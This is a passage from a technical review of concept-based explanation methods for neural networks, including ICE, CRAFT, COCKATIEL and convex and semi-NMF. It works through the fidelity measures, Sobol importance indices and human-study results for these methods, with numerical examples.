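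The contributions for a single picture also become ambiguous. In the reconstruction (2, 1, 1.5), concept 1 supplies 1 of the 1.5 in channel 3 and concept 2 supplies the other 0.5. The logit for class B is 0.5. Kůr and colleagues consider three ways of assigning contributions: pass the concept alone through the head and subtract the output at zero, remove it from the full reconstruction and record the drop, or multiply its strength by the derivative. Each method gives a different answer for this picture.

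| Rule | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Sum | Reconstruction's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Concept removed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Strength × derivative | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Neither concept passes the threshold by itself, so each adds nothing to the logit alone. When both are present, removing either one lowers the logit from 0.5 to zero, so each adds the full 0.5 given the other. The derivative does not depend on the threshold once the activation has passed it.

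Kůr and colleagues prove that the three rules agree whenever the path from concept strengths to logit is affine, which means linear plus a constant. The contributions and the constant then add up exactly to the reconstruction's logit. For smooth paths that aren't affine, they prove that the gap between this sum and the reconstruction's output is at most

M √(E[‖u‖⁴]),

where M limits how fast the gradient can change, u contains the concept strengths, and E denotes the average over inputs. The threshold example falls outside this theorem because its gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Where the theorem does apply, it may say little in practice. In a test with a nonlinear network in place of multiplication by Wᵀ, their bound on the total error of the contributions was 100 to 1,000 times the actual error or thereabouts.

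This is a strong practical reason to cut just before pooling. However, the explanation then covers only the last step of the classifier, so it shows how the head combines the concepts but not how the encoder computes them.

### Two measures of fidelity

Zhang and colleagues measure fidelity in two ways. Label agreement is the share of inputs for which the original and the recomputed prediction have the same top class:

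number of inputs with argmax h(reconstruction) = argmax h(activation), divided by n.

Comparing the recomputed predictions with the classifier's original predictions corrects one weakness of the completeness score, which compares them with the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a husky, the reconstruction must lead to the same mistake to count as faithful.

The other measure is the relative error of the class score. For one input and class k, it is

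|h_k(reconstruction) − h_k(activation)| / |h_k(activation)|.

In the example, label agreement is perfect, but the score error is 0.1/1.9, or 5%, for class A and 0.2/1.7, or 12%, for class B. Score error therefore measures changes in the scores even when the top class stays the same.

Both measures can be high even when the reconstruction is poor. Suppose all the test pictures show zebras, the classifier recognises 80% of them, and the head has no bias. A dictionary with just one direction, the average zebra activation, reconstructs each picture as a multiple of that average. This only scales the logits by a positive number, which doesn't change their order, so every picture gets the same top class, presumably "zebra". Label agreement is then 80%, although the explanation can't distinguish one zebra picture from another.

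Adding the same constant to every score changes the score error but not the probabilities. In the example, adding 10 to both biases reduces the error for class A from 5% to 0.8%, because the same gap of 0.1 is now divided by 11.9. When a score is close to zero, even a negligible gap produces a very large error. Comparing methods on the same classifier and pictures avoids most of this problem, because the denominators are then the same for every method.

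### How much of the prediction survived

Zhang and colleagues compared a range of factorisation methods on two requirements, fidelity and interpretability, and report superior performance for NMF.

How much of the prediction survives depends on the class: Bhusal and colleagues later found that ICE's reconstructions lost notable accuracy on some classes.

On fidelity alone, PCA should do best and clustering worst. PCA has the smallest squared error that any r directions can achieve, and NMF minimises the same error but allows no negative values, so it can't do better. Clustering is the most restricted because it replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, as if every concept row had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. An activation halfway between two centres has to go to one of them.

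But this argument concerns the error in the activations, and none of the three methods takes the head into account. Kůr and colleagues supply the missing link. Let L be the largest factor by which the head can amplify a change in its input. Then

fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error,

where both errors are root mean squares over the inputs. For a single logit of a linear head, L is the length of the corresponding column of H. The inequality follows because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths.

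In the example, both columns have length 1 and the residual has length 0.245, so neither logit can change by more than 0.245. The actual changes were 0.1 and 0.2. The lead of A over B depends on the difference between the columns, (1, 0, −1), which has length 1.41, so the lead can change by at most 0.35 and a larger lead can't be reversed. The actual lead was only 0.2, so the inequality didn't guarantee that the prediction would stay the same. It did because leaving out the residual happened to increase the lead.

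Kůr and colleagues tested how loose this limit is in practice on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They factorised its activations with PCA, NMF, k-means, a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as a few active entries of a large dictionary) and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. They used 5, 25 and 50 concepts and ran each fit with three random seeds. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the limit when they factorised the pooled activations, and about a tenth when they factorised the grids before pooling. These proportions hardly varied with the method or the number of concepts.

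They attribute the gap to the errors lying mostly in directions to which the head is insensitive, and to errors at different positions partly cancelling when the head averaged over them. This is reassuring about a factorisation that ignores the head, but it isn't evidence that NMF preserves the information the head uses, because an error scattered at random over 2,048 channels would also mostly miss the head's most sensitive direction.

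The same experiment is relevant to the trained function in the completeness score. Kůr and colleagues trained new heads to predict the classifier's outputs directly from the concept strengths, without requiring them to use the concept directions. The best of these heads reduced the error by about 9% compared with multiplying by Wᵀ and using the original head. So requiring predictions to go through the concept directions, which makes ICE's recomputed predictions meaningful, adds little error, at least in this network's last layers and compared with the heads they tried.

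### Whether people could recognise the concepts

Zhang and colleagues also required concepts to be meaningful to people. They tested this with human participants, and the results supported using NMF.

An advantage over PCA is plausible because PCA allows negative strengths. A PCA direction can have a positive strength in one picture and a negative strength in another, and the pictures at the two ends may have nothing in common that a person could name.

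Human experiments like these can measure only how interpretable the explanations are, because a person may recognise a concept that the classifier ignores. The evidence on faithfulness has to come from the recomputed predictions. However, *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) says the human experiments showed that ICE's explanations are both more interpretable and more faithful than ACE's.

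A fidelity score cannot replace a test with people. When negative strengths are allowed, any set of directions that spans the same space gives the same best reconstruction, and so the same fidelity, whether or not the individual directions mean anything to a person. In *Coherentice*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2024) criticise the field's reliance on fidelity as the main test of faithfulness, and extend ICE with a measure of how consistent each concept is.

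## Changing concept strengths to measure their importance, 2022 to 2023

When several layers follow the chosen one, ICE weights a concept by its average derivative, which can be wrong for every picture. Fel and colleagues posted CRAFT in 2022 and published it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. To measure importance, CRAFT randomly lowers the strengths in the concept row, runs the head on the altered reconstructions, and calculates how much of the variation in the output involves each concept. It also splits unclear concepts into finer ones and draws a heatmap for each concept.

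### From crops to a concept row

The basic procedure resembles ICE, but uses crops instead of grid positions:

1. Collect pictures that the classifier assigns to one class.
2. Cut random crops from them and enlarge each crop to the size the network expects.
3. Run the crops through the encoder and pool the result, so that each crop gives one row of A.
4. Factorise A with NMF. Fel and colleagues use 25 concepts in all their experiments.
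5. For a new picture, which can be a whole photograph, pool its activations and solve the NNLS problem for its concept row.

The grey padding that ACE puts around its segments can affect the activations. Crops need no padding, and they resemble the training inputs of many current classifiers, which are trained on crops. But a rectangular crop around a saw blade also includes whatever is behind the blade.

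Fel and colleagues show the crops in which a concept is strongest. To help people name it, they also generate pictures by adjusting the pixels until the activation is large and points along the concept direction. For the class "chain saw", they interpreted two concepts as parts of the saw, the engine and the blade, and four others as a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. They admit that some concepts are hard to label and that choosing a label invites confirmation bias.

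A control run of the same procedure on a ResNet-50 with random weights produced "chain saw" concepts that were mostly groups of crops with similar colours. So the more specific concepts depend on what the trained network learned, not only on the cropping and factorising.

### Grass at the top and at the bottom

Fel and colleagues give another reason for departing from ICE. They write that it operates on convolutional kernels and so finds localised concepts, treating grass at the bottom of a picture as a different concept from grass at the top. Fel repeats the claim in his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024).

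ICE assigns concepts using only channel values, not position. Zhang and colleagues give every grid position its own row of A, which contains the channel values there, and fit one dictionary to all the rows. If grass produces the same activation at the top and bottom of an image, the two rows are identical and get the same concept row.

The claim would be true if each picture had one row, with a separate column for each channel at each position. A concept direction would then specify where in the grid each channel is active. In ResNet-50, that direction would have 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 entries, whereas ICE's directions have 2,048.

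A weaker version of the claim could still hold. Each position in a late layer responds to a large region of the picture, and Zhang and colleagues note that different positions respond to different regions. The activation for grass at the bottom may therefore partly reflect the dog standing on it, while grass at the top may border the sky. NMF might find two grass concepts in some classes, but it would be separating them by their surroundings. A crop that contains only grass excludes those surroundings. Neither paper reports an experiment on this.

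### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

A classifier's last layer has to separate the classes with a linear map, and the activations of pictures in the same class tend to become more alike on the way there. Fel and colleagues argue that distinct concepts can merge in the process, which leaves a late direction that covers several things at once. When a person can't make sense of concept j, they go back to an earlier layer:

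1. Find the crops with the highest 10% of values in column j of U.
2. Run these crops through a shorter encoder, which stops at an earlier layer.
3. Factorise the activations there. The new directions are the sub-concepts of concept j.

With 2,000 crops, the new activation matrix would have 200 rows. The user can repeat the steps at an even earlier layer to build a hierarchy of concepts for the class.

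However, the sub-concepts are linked to their parent only by the choice of crops, which are those in which the parent is strong. No equation connects them. The new factorisation approximates everything the earlier layer produces for these crops, including features that contribute nothing to concept j, and the strengths of the sub-concepts don't add up to the strength of the parent.

To see whether sub-concepts are easier to understand than concepts, Fel and colleagues tested 73 unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In the intruder test, each person saw five crops from the same class and had to pick the one that came from a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Everyone did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts.

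Participants then made 15 choices. In each, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and decided which of two groups of crops it fitted better.

| | Experts (36) | Non-experts (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| p value of the difference | 0.18 | 0.043 |
| Chose the sub-concept | 76.1% | 75.0% |
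| p value of the preference | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

In the intruder tests, people recognised both kinds of group well above chance. The evidence that splitting helps is weaker, because the improvement was five or six percentage points and, for the experts, could easily have been due to chance.

The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer statistically, but one would expect the same preference for any narrower group of similar crops. For example, if a group of dog parts contains a group of ears, most people will put an ear with the ears. Showing that the earlier layer matters would require comparing the sub-concepts with sub-groups made more simply, such as by clustering the same crops at the original layer.

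### Random masks and the total Sobol index

A user needs to recognise the concepts and know how much the output depends on each one. Fel and colleagues object to TCAV's derivative because neural network gradients are noisy, and say the problem gets worse the farther the layer is from the output. They instead use sensitivity analysis, which studies how variation in a model's inputs produces variation in its output.

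They multiply each concept strength by a mask, a random number between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 leaves the concept as it is, and a mask of 0 removes it. For the concept row u, the masks m = (m₁, …, m_r) and class k, the recomputed logit is

Y = h_k((u ⊙ m)Wᵀ),

where ⊙ denotes multiplication entry by entry. The masks are independent, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The variance of Y, its average squared distance from its mean, measures how much the logit changes as the masks change. The total Sobol index of concept j is

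S_j = E[Var(Y | all masks except m_j)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the variance of Y when m_j varies and every other mask is fixed, averaged over the possible values of the other masks. An index of 0 means that changing the concept never changes the logit.

Fel and colleagues estimate the numerator as half the average squared difference between paired outputs. Both outputs in a pair use the same masks except for concept j, which gets a new one. With 25 concepts, each set of masks requires 26 runs of the head, one for the original set and one for each changed mask. The encoder runs only once per picture. The masks come from a quasi-Monte Carlo sequence, which covers the possible values more evenly than ordinary random numbers.

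### The index for a linear head

For a linear head, there is no need to sample. As in ICE, each concept makes a fixed contribution to the logit, c_j = u_j(WᵀH)_jk. A mask multiplies this contribution, so

Y = b_k + m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + m_rc_r.

A uniform random number between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12. Multiplying it by c_j multiplies the variance by c_j², and the variances of independent terms add up:

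Var(Y) = (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_r²) / 12.

If every mask except m_j is fixed, only the term m_jc_j varies. Its variance is c_j²/12 whatever the other masks are, so this is the numerator of the index. Dividing gives

S_j = c_j² / (c₁² + c₂² + … + c_r²),

which is the concept's squared contribution over the sum of all squared contributions. In the running example, the concept row is (1, 0.5), and the indices are as follows:

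| | Contribution to A | Index for A | Contribution to B | Index for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 2 | 4/4 = 1 | 1 | 1/1.25 = 0.8 |
| Concept 2 | 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 0.5 | 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 |

Unlike ICE's weights, the index doesn't depend on the scale of the directions, because the contributions don't. But squaring exaggerates differences, so although concept 1 contributes twice as much as concept 2 to the logit of class B, its index is four times as large.

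Squaring also removes the sign of each concept's effect. Concept 1 adds 2 − 1 = 1 to A's lead over B, and concept 2 adds 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The indices for the lead are again 0.8 and 0.2, which don't show that concept 2 favours B. A user who saw only the indices might list both concepts as reasons for predicting A.

So for one picture and a linear head, the Sobol indices contain less information than ICE's contributions. The complaint about noisy gradients doesn't apply either, because a linear head has the same gradient everywhere. If random masks have an advantage, it must be for earlier layers, where concepts can interact.

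### When concepts interact

In the nonlinear example above, the logit of class B is the larger of 0 and channel 3 minus 1, and the two concepts supply 1 and 0.5 to channel 3. The masked logit is therefore

Y = max(0, m₁ + 0.5m₂ − 1).

The effect of changing one mask depends on the value of the other.

The index is based on the Sobol-Hoeffding decomposition, which divides the variance of Y among single concepts, pairs and larger groups. Here, concept 1 alone accounts for 52% of the variance and concept 2 alone for 16%. The remaining 32% comes from their interaction. The total index counts this interaction for both concepts, so it is 0.84 for concept 1 and 0.48 for concept 2.

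Each index measures how much of the variance involves that concept. The two add up to 1.32, so they are not shares of the logit. With 25 concepts, the decomposition has more than 33 million groups, but one can get the total index from the pairs of outputs described above without computing each group's share.

The derivative, which is 1 for both concepts above the threshold and 0 below it, misses this interaction.

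### Deleting and inserting concepts

Concept deletion tests whether a ranking puts the important concepts first. It starts from the full reconstruction, sets the concept strengths to zero one at a time in ranked order, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is good, the score falls quickly. Concept insertion starts with all strengths at zero and restores them in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. Researchers first used these tests on images, removing or adding the pixels that a heatmap marked as important.

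In the running example, deleting concept 1 leaves the concept row (0, 0.5) and the reconstruction (0, 1, 0.5). The logits are then 0 for class A and 0.5 for class B, so the prediction changes from A to B. Deleting concept 2 leaves logits of 2 for A and 1 for B, so the prediction stays A. The table shows the logit of class A for both possible orders.

| Test | Start | After one concept | After both |
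|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, concept 1 first | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion, concept 2 first | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Insertion, concept 1 first | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Insertion, concept 2 first | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Deletion starts from the reconstruction, so the first logit is 2 rather than the original 1.9. The residual is missing at every step, so the tests can't show whether the factorisation left out something the classifier needs. A poor dictionary can still produce a steep curve. If it contains only one direction, the average zebra activation, deleting that direction removes the whole reconstruction in one step.

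Ignoring the sign of a concept's contribution can also worsen results on these tests. Suppose three concepts contribute 3, −2 and 1 to a logit of 2. Their Sobol indices are about 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. Deleting the concepts in that order gives logits of −1, 1 and 0. The score rises at the second step because deleting the second concept removes evidence against the class. Deleting them in order of signed contribution, from highest to lowest, gives −1, −2 and 0, which is a better result on the test.

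Fel and colleagues used both tests to compare Sobol rankings with TCAV rankings. They used 100,000 randomly chosen pictures and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves in both tests. It also did better when they replaced NMF with PCA or with two other ways of finding directions. They present the results as curves and don't give a number for the size of the advantage.

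The comparison is less informative than its scale suggests, because the paper does not report which layer was factorised. If the part of the network after that layer was linear, every TCAV score was 0 or 1, so TCAV could only sort the 25 concepts into two groups. Sobol would then easily beat TCAV, but so would almost any measure that accounted for the size of a contribution. Beating TCAV at an earlier layer would be better evidence for random masks.

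Sobol rankings have another advantage in this comparison because the Sobol index measures how the output responds when concept strengths fall towards zero, and the tests score a ranking by setting strengths to zero. TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step from the original activation, which the tests do not evaluate.

Fel and colleagues saw little variation between the five runs, which reassured them about the method's stability. But two different dictionaries could produce scores that fall equally fast, so similar curves don't show that the runs found similar concepts. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not find the same factors each time.

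### Activations that the head may never meet

A masked reconstruction may be unlike any activations the encoder produces. If so, the head's output for it may be weak evidence of how the classifier handles ordinary images.

With 25 concepts, most masked reconstructions are far from the original. The average mask value is 0.5, so if all the concepts are equally strong, the total strength after masking is between about 39% and 61% of the original in 95% of cases. The chance that every concept keeps at least half its strength is about 1 in 33 million. Masking concepts independently also separates ones that normally occur together, such as a dog's eyes and nose.

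With NMF, no mask can produce the negative activations that a ReLU rules out. Fel points out that PCA can produce them even without masks. He also describes NMF's reconstructions as within the normal range of activations, but he measured this without changing the concept strengths. Weakening 25 concepts by different random amounts alters the activations much more.

When the head is linear, unusual activations are as harmless here as in ICE, but with a nonlinear head they can change the measured importance of a concept. In the threshold example, three quarters of the masked versions have a logit of exactly zero, although the original reconstruction is above the threshold. If the masks are drawn between 0.9 and 1 instead, every version stays above the threshold and the head behaves like a linear one. The index of concept 1 is then 0.8, and that of concept 2 falls from 0.48 to 0.2, although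 the picture, the dictionary and the classifier are the same.

Both results are valid because small changes show what matters near the actual activation, while large ones show what would happen if concepts were largely missing. But a user who sees only "importance 0.48" can't tell how much of that score comes from activations that no picture would produce.

Deletion and insertion tests can't establish whether a concept ranking holds for realistic inputs, because they also use unusual activations. Insertion, for example, starts with no concepts at all. A ranking could therefore score well by accurately reflecting how the head responds to unrealistic inputs.

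One way to stay closer to ordinary activations is to move strengths towards a typical value instead of zero. The general formula in CRAFT already allows for this:

masked strength = u_jm_j + μ(1 − m_j),

where μ is a baseline that Fel and colleagues set to zero. One could use a separate baseline for each concept, namely its average strength in the class. But this changes the meaning of importance. If every zebra picture had the same amount of stripes, the masks would leave that amount unchanged, and stripes would get an index of 0. The index would then show which concepts make this picture's score differ from that of a typical zebra, not which ones the score depends on.

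### From concept strengths back to pixels

ICE gets a heatmap directly from the strengths at each grid position. CRAFT pools the activations before it fits the concept row, so Fel and colleagues locate a concept by applying existing heatmap methods to its strength instead of a class score.

Many of these methods require calculating how the strength changes when a pixel changes. By the chain rule, this is the derivative of the strength with respect to the activation multiplied by the derivative of the activation with respect to the pixel. Standard software computes the second derivative in this product. The first is harder to compute because the strength comes from an NNLS solver and has no single formula to differentiate.

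The solver's answer does satisfy a set of conditions, however, and one can differentiate those. For a fixed dictionary, they are

(uWᵀ − a)W − v = 0, u_jv_j = 0, u_j ≥ 0, v_j ≥ 0.

The auxiliary number v_j is the rate at which the error rises as the strength of concept j increases. If that strength is positive, v_j must be zero, since otherwise a slightly different strength would fit better.

When the activation changes slightly, u and v must change in such a way that the conditions still hold. This determines the derivative without going back through the solver's steps, an approach known as implicit differentiation. If F(u, v, a) = 0 stands for the equations, the derivatives of u and v with respect to a are

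−(∂F/∂(u, v))⁻¹ ∂F/∂a.

With the running dictionary and the activation (1.9, 0.9, 1.7), both concepts are present. The derivative of concept 1's strength with respect to the three channels is (10, −2, 4)/24, or about (0.42, −0.08, 0.17). The value for channel 2 is negative, even though direction 1 doesn't use that channel, because increasing channel 2 raises the strength of concept 2, which then accounts for more of channel 3 and leaves less for concept 1.

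For the activation (2, 0, 0.5), the NNLS solution is (0.9, 0), and v₂ is 0.4. Concept 2 is absent and stays absent after a tiny change, so its derivative is zero. The derivative for concept 1 is (0.4, 0, 0.2). Ordinary least squares would give the same derivatives as before, including nonzero ones for concept 2. A heatmap based on them would mark pixels for a concept that the picture doesn't contain. Fel and colleagues reject the ordinary solution because it ignores the non-negativity constraint.

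The method needed its own solver because common NMF software doesn't return the auxiliary numbers. It solves the corresponding equations step by step instead of computing the large inverse in the formula. One can also avoid derivatives by covering parts of the picture and solving the NNLS problem again each time.

The resulting heatmap marks the pixels that affect a concept's strength. It doesn't show whether the concept affects the prediction, so a user has to read it together with the importance scores.

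Fel used this combination to examine a ResNet-50 that classifies railway signals. For red and orange signals, the most important concepts were centred on the light. For white signals, the most important concept was a distortion along the borders of the pictures. The distortion seems to have been introduced by accident when the data was prepared, and a classifier that depends on it could fail on pictures from another source.

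He already suspected the edge of the frame from earlier heatmaps, and used CRAFT to refine that suspicion. Removing the distortion from the pictures and rerunning the whole classifier would be a more direct test. He also found lower-ranked concepts that still contributed to the scores of other signals, and conjectured that ordinary heatmaps can hide these concepts.

### Whether the explanations helped people predict the classifier

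Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict what a classifier will do. They followed a protocol from an earlier study with 1,150 online participants. In each of three sessions, a participant studies five pictures with the classifier's predictions and an explanation. The participant then predicts the classifier's output for seven new pictures without explanations. The utility score is the average accuracy over the sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who never saw explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

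The three tasks were to detect a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, to work out how a classifier distinguishes leaves that non-experts find difficult to classify, and to understand the errors of a classifier of red foxes and kit foxes. The table includes Grad-CAM and saliency, two methods that produce ordinary heatmaps from gradients.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
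|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT with concept heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

On images of huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's full explanations predicted the classifier's output correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for those who saw Grad-CAM and 62% for those who saw no explanations. People who saw only the concepts did slightly better than those who saw Grad-CAM, and adding the concept heatmaps improved their accuracy further.

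In the leaf task, CRAFT's average accuracy was 86%, compared with 85% for the best ordinary heatmap, which is too small a lead to be meaningful. Fel and colleagues write that their approach significantly improves results in two of the three tasks, but they report no significance test for these scores. The groups were also small. The full explanations were shown to 32 people in the husky task, 32 in the leaf task and 22 in the fox task. The stated total for the husky task is 84, but its three groups add up to 76. The new participants saw only ACE or a version of CRAFT, so the scores for ordinary heatmaps apparently come from the earlier study, and differences between the groups of participants could account for part of a small gap.

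In the fox task, no explanation method beat the baseline. Average accuracy was 52% with CRAFT and 60% without explanations. Accuracy with CRAFT also fell as people saw more examples, from 56.5% in the first session to 50.6% and then 49.4%, which is about chance level for two classes. Perhaps the two species share most of the concepts that people could recognise, such as ears or fur, and the explanations drew attention to features that didn't separate them.

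## Text models, transformers and negative activations, 2023 to 2025

ICE and CRAFT both rely on ReLU to make the activations they factorise non-negative. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, most layers can produce negative activations. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block adds its output, which can be positive or negative, to a running total called the residual stream. Inside the blocks, many transformers replace ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that outputs values as low as about −0.17 for some negative inputs.

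A product of non-negative factors cannot be negative, so if an activation is −0.5 in some channel, an error of at least 0.5 remains at any rank. Simple repairs also have drawbacks. If the activation is (2, 1, −0.5) and the head's logit for class B equals channel 3, setting the negative entry to zero before factorising raises that logit from −0.5 to 0, even if the factorisation is then perfect. Adding 0.5 to every entry loses no information, since one can subtract it after the reconstruction. But an activation of zero becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so the dictionary needs concepts just to rebuild the constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise warns that preprocessing may distort the structure of the activation space.

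### Adding a ReLU to a text classifier

Jourdan and colleagues adapted CRAFT to text in a method called COCKATIEL, which they tested mainly on RoBERTa, a transformer with a small two-layer classification head. To get non-negative activations, they changed the classifier by adding a ReLU after the first layer of the head. The rest of the procedure follows CRAFT, with excerpts in place of crops. Each excerpt is a whole text or a sentence of at least six words, and its row of A comes from the last layer with non-negative activations. To find the words behind a concept, they delete one word at a time and record how far the concept's strength falls.

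The description suggests that the cut comes directly after the added ReLU. If so, only one linear layer follows it, and the simple formula for the Sobol index with a linear head applies. The explanation doesn't cover the attention layers, which move information between tokens, because they are all in the encoder.

Jourdan and colleagues say their method doesn't require training a new model, which is true if the classifier already has a ReLU in the right place. If it doesn't, the user has to insert one and probably fine-tune again, and the explanation then describes the altered classifier.

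The deletion step, as written, also has a weakness because its formula fits each concept direction to the activation separately, although the directions overlap. Suppose the dictionary is still (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1), and deleting a word changes the activation from (2, 1, 1.5) to (2, 0, 1). A joint fit gives the concept rows (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), so the word expresses only concept 2. Separate fits give (1.1, 0.7) and (1, 0.2), so the word appears to express 0.1 of concept 1 as well.

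### Beer and film reviews

To check whether the concepts resemble human ones, Jourdan and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict whether a beer review's overall score was above 3, without giving it labels for appearance, aroma, palate or taste. They then used 994 reviews in which people had marked the passages about each of these aspects. For each aspect, they looked for the concept whose words best matched the marked passages, as measured by F1, which combines the share of the concept's words that were marked with the share of marked words that the concept included.

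The fairest comparison is with ConRAT, which also learns from the overall score alone but builds its concepts into a new classifier. The other methods trained on each aspect's ratings. The table shows F1 scores as percentages.

| Aspect | COCKATIEL, 20 concepts | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| Aroma | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| Palate | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| Taste | 48.4 | 42.4 |

With 10 concepts, COCKATIEL's average fell only from 47 to 45.5. Its advantage over ConRAT comes from finding more of the marked text. At 20 concepts, its average recall was 58.4%, compared with 39.7% for ConRAT, though its precision was slightly lower.

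These scores would probably be lower on new reviews, because the researchers chose the best concept for each aspect using the same 994 reviews they used for scoring. They point out that they also ignored how important the concepts were to the classifier. The test therefore shows that a direction roughly matching "appearance" exists in the layer, but not whether the classifier uses it.

To test faithfulness, they ran concept insertion and deletion on a RoBERTa that classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Deleting concepts in Sobol order worsened the prediction faster than deleting them in random order, and much faster than the reverse order. The three orders ranked the same way for insertion. Both curves are averages over ten sets of 10,000 reviews. IMDB contains only 50,000 reviews, so the sets must overlap, and the spread between them understates the uncertainty. A random order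 is also a weak baseline, because with a linear head, ranking concepts by the size of their contribution should beat it almost by construction.

The researchers found three important concepts per class in RoBERTa and named them by hand, with labels such as "the worst movie" and "boring/stupid movie". They found one per class in an LSTM, a simpler network, and took this as a sign that it represents the task in a more basic way. They may be right, but the LSTM examples come from a factorisation with 5 concepts and the RoBERTa examples from one with 20, which could explain part of the difference. They did not test whether the explanations help people predict the classifier's output.

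In her doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) later used such concepts to change activations. The TaCo method removes the concepts that contribute most to predicting a sensitive attribute.

### Directions as averages of data points

Convex NMF leaves the network alone and changes the factorisation. It requires every concept direction to be a weighted average of rows of A:

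Wᵀ = GA, so that A ≈ UGA,

where G has r rows and n columns, all its entries are non-negative, and each row sums to 1. The strengths in U must also be non-negative. A itself can contain negative numbers, and so can the directions. Averaging (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1) with weights 0.75 and 0.25, for instance, gives the direction (1.5, 0.5, −0.5).

The weights in G show which inputs each concept direction came from, and no direction can lie far from the recorded activations. But anything common to all the inputs also ends up in every direction. If channel 5 is near 10 for every input, it is near 10 in every direction too.

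Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, chose convex NMF because GELU produces negative activations. They mostly factorised the keys, the vectors an attention layer uses to determine which tokens to combine. A linear map produces the keys, so they would have negative entries even in a network with ReLU. In each of 30 videos, they grouped neighbouring positions with similar features into regions extending through space and time, and averaged each region to get one row of the matrix.

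Their printed formula doesn't quite match this layout. They put regions in rows and then average columns, which would mix channels, so the formula is convex NMF over data points only if one transposes the matrix.

Removing one concept at a time had little effect, because transformers are robust to small disturbances in their attention layers. Kowal and colleagues instead removed large random sets of concepts from all layers at once, usually 4,000 times. A concept's importance is the total drop in performance over the sets that included it, divided by the number of sets drawn. On VideoMAE, a model that recognises actions, removing concepts in order of importance gave a score of 0.094 (lower is better). With random crops cut from the video, the score was 0.240 when concepts were removed one at a time and 0.157 with the new ranking.

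They also ranked VideoMAE's attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, by their importance for six kinds of spill. Removing the least important third of the heads raised accuracy on those classes from 37.1% to 41.4%, and removing half gave 37.8%. They ranked the heads on training videos and measured accuracy on different ones, so this is decent evidence that the ranking finds heads the model doesn't need, at least for a narrow set of classes.

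Kowal and colleagues remove a concept by blanking out the positions assigned to it, which deletes everything there, including the residual. ICE and CRAFT subtract only the concept's own term from the reconstruction. Blanking out positions therefore gives weaker evidence about the concept directions.

### Letting only the strengths be non-negative

Semi-NMF drops the restriction on W altogether:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F over all U ≥ 0 and any W.

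When the strengths U are fixed, the best directions W can now be computed exactly, as Wᵀ = (UᵀU)⁻¹UᵀA. Every convex NMF solution is also a valid semi-NMF solution, so at a given rank the best semi-NMF fit is at least as good as the best convex NMF fit. The best PCA fit is at least as good as either.

Semi-NMF allows negative entries in its directions, so one direction can cancel part of another. This weakens Lee and Seung's argument that non-negativity yields parts. For example, the directions (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1) with strengths 1 and 0.5 add up to (2, 1, −0.5), and the second cancels half of what the first contributes to channel 3.

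Semi-NMF with r + 1 concepts can reproduce any PCA reconstruction of rank r. The concepts are the r PCA directions and one more, equal to minus their sum. Adding the same amount to all r + 1 strengths leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so one can raise them until none is negative. Requiring non-negative strengths therefore rules out very little, and something else has to make the concepts readable.

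*A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* adds a penalty on the strengths. For a new activation a, its concept row minimises

‖a − uWᵀ‖² + λ(u₁ + … + u_r) over all u ≥ 0.

This penalty favours rows with few active concepts, but also shrinks the strengths that remain. Suppose a equals a single concept direction of squared length 5. The true strength is 1, but λ = 1 gives a fitted strength of 0.9, so the reconstruction passed to the head is 10% too short.

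### Semi-NMF on a language model's neurons

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) make the directions sparse instead. Each transformer block contains a small two-layer network, the MLP, whose first layer produces the activations of thousands of neurons. They factorise a matrix of these activations, with one row per token, and after each update keep only the largest 1% of entries in each direction (5% for the small model GPT-2), so each concept is a short list of neurons with positive or negative weights.

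They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 with 100 to 400 concepts, using 200 sentences that a language model wrote about 20 topics. Another model named each concept from the tokens or contexts in which it was strongest. For more than 75% of the concepts, new sentences written to fit the name matched the concept better than neutral sentences did. Publicly available sparse autoencoders, the other main technique for finding directions in language models, did about equally well.

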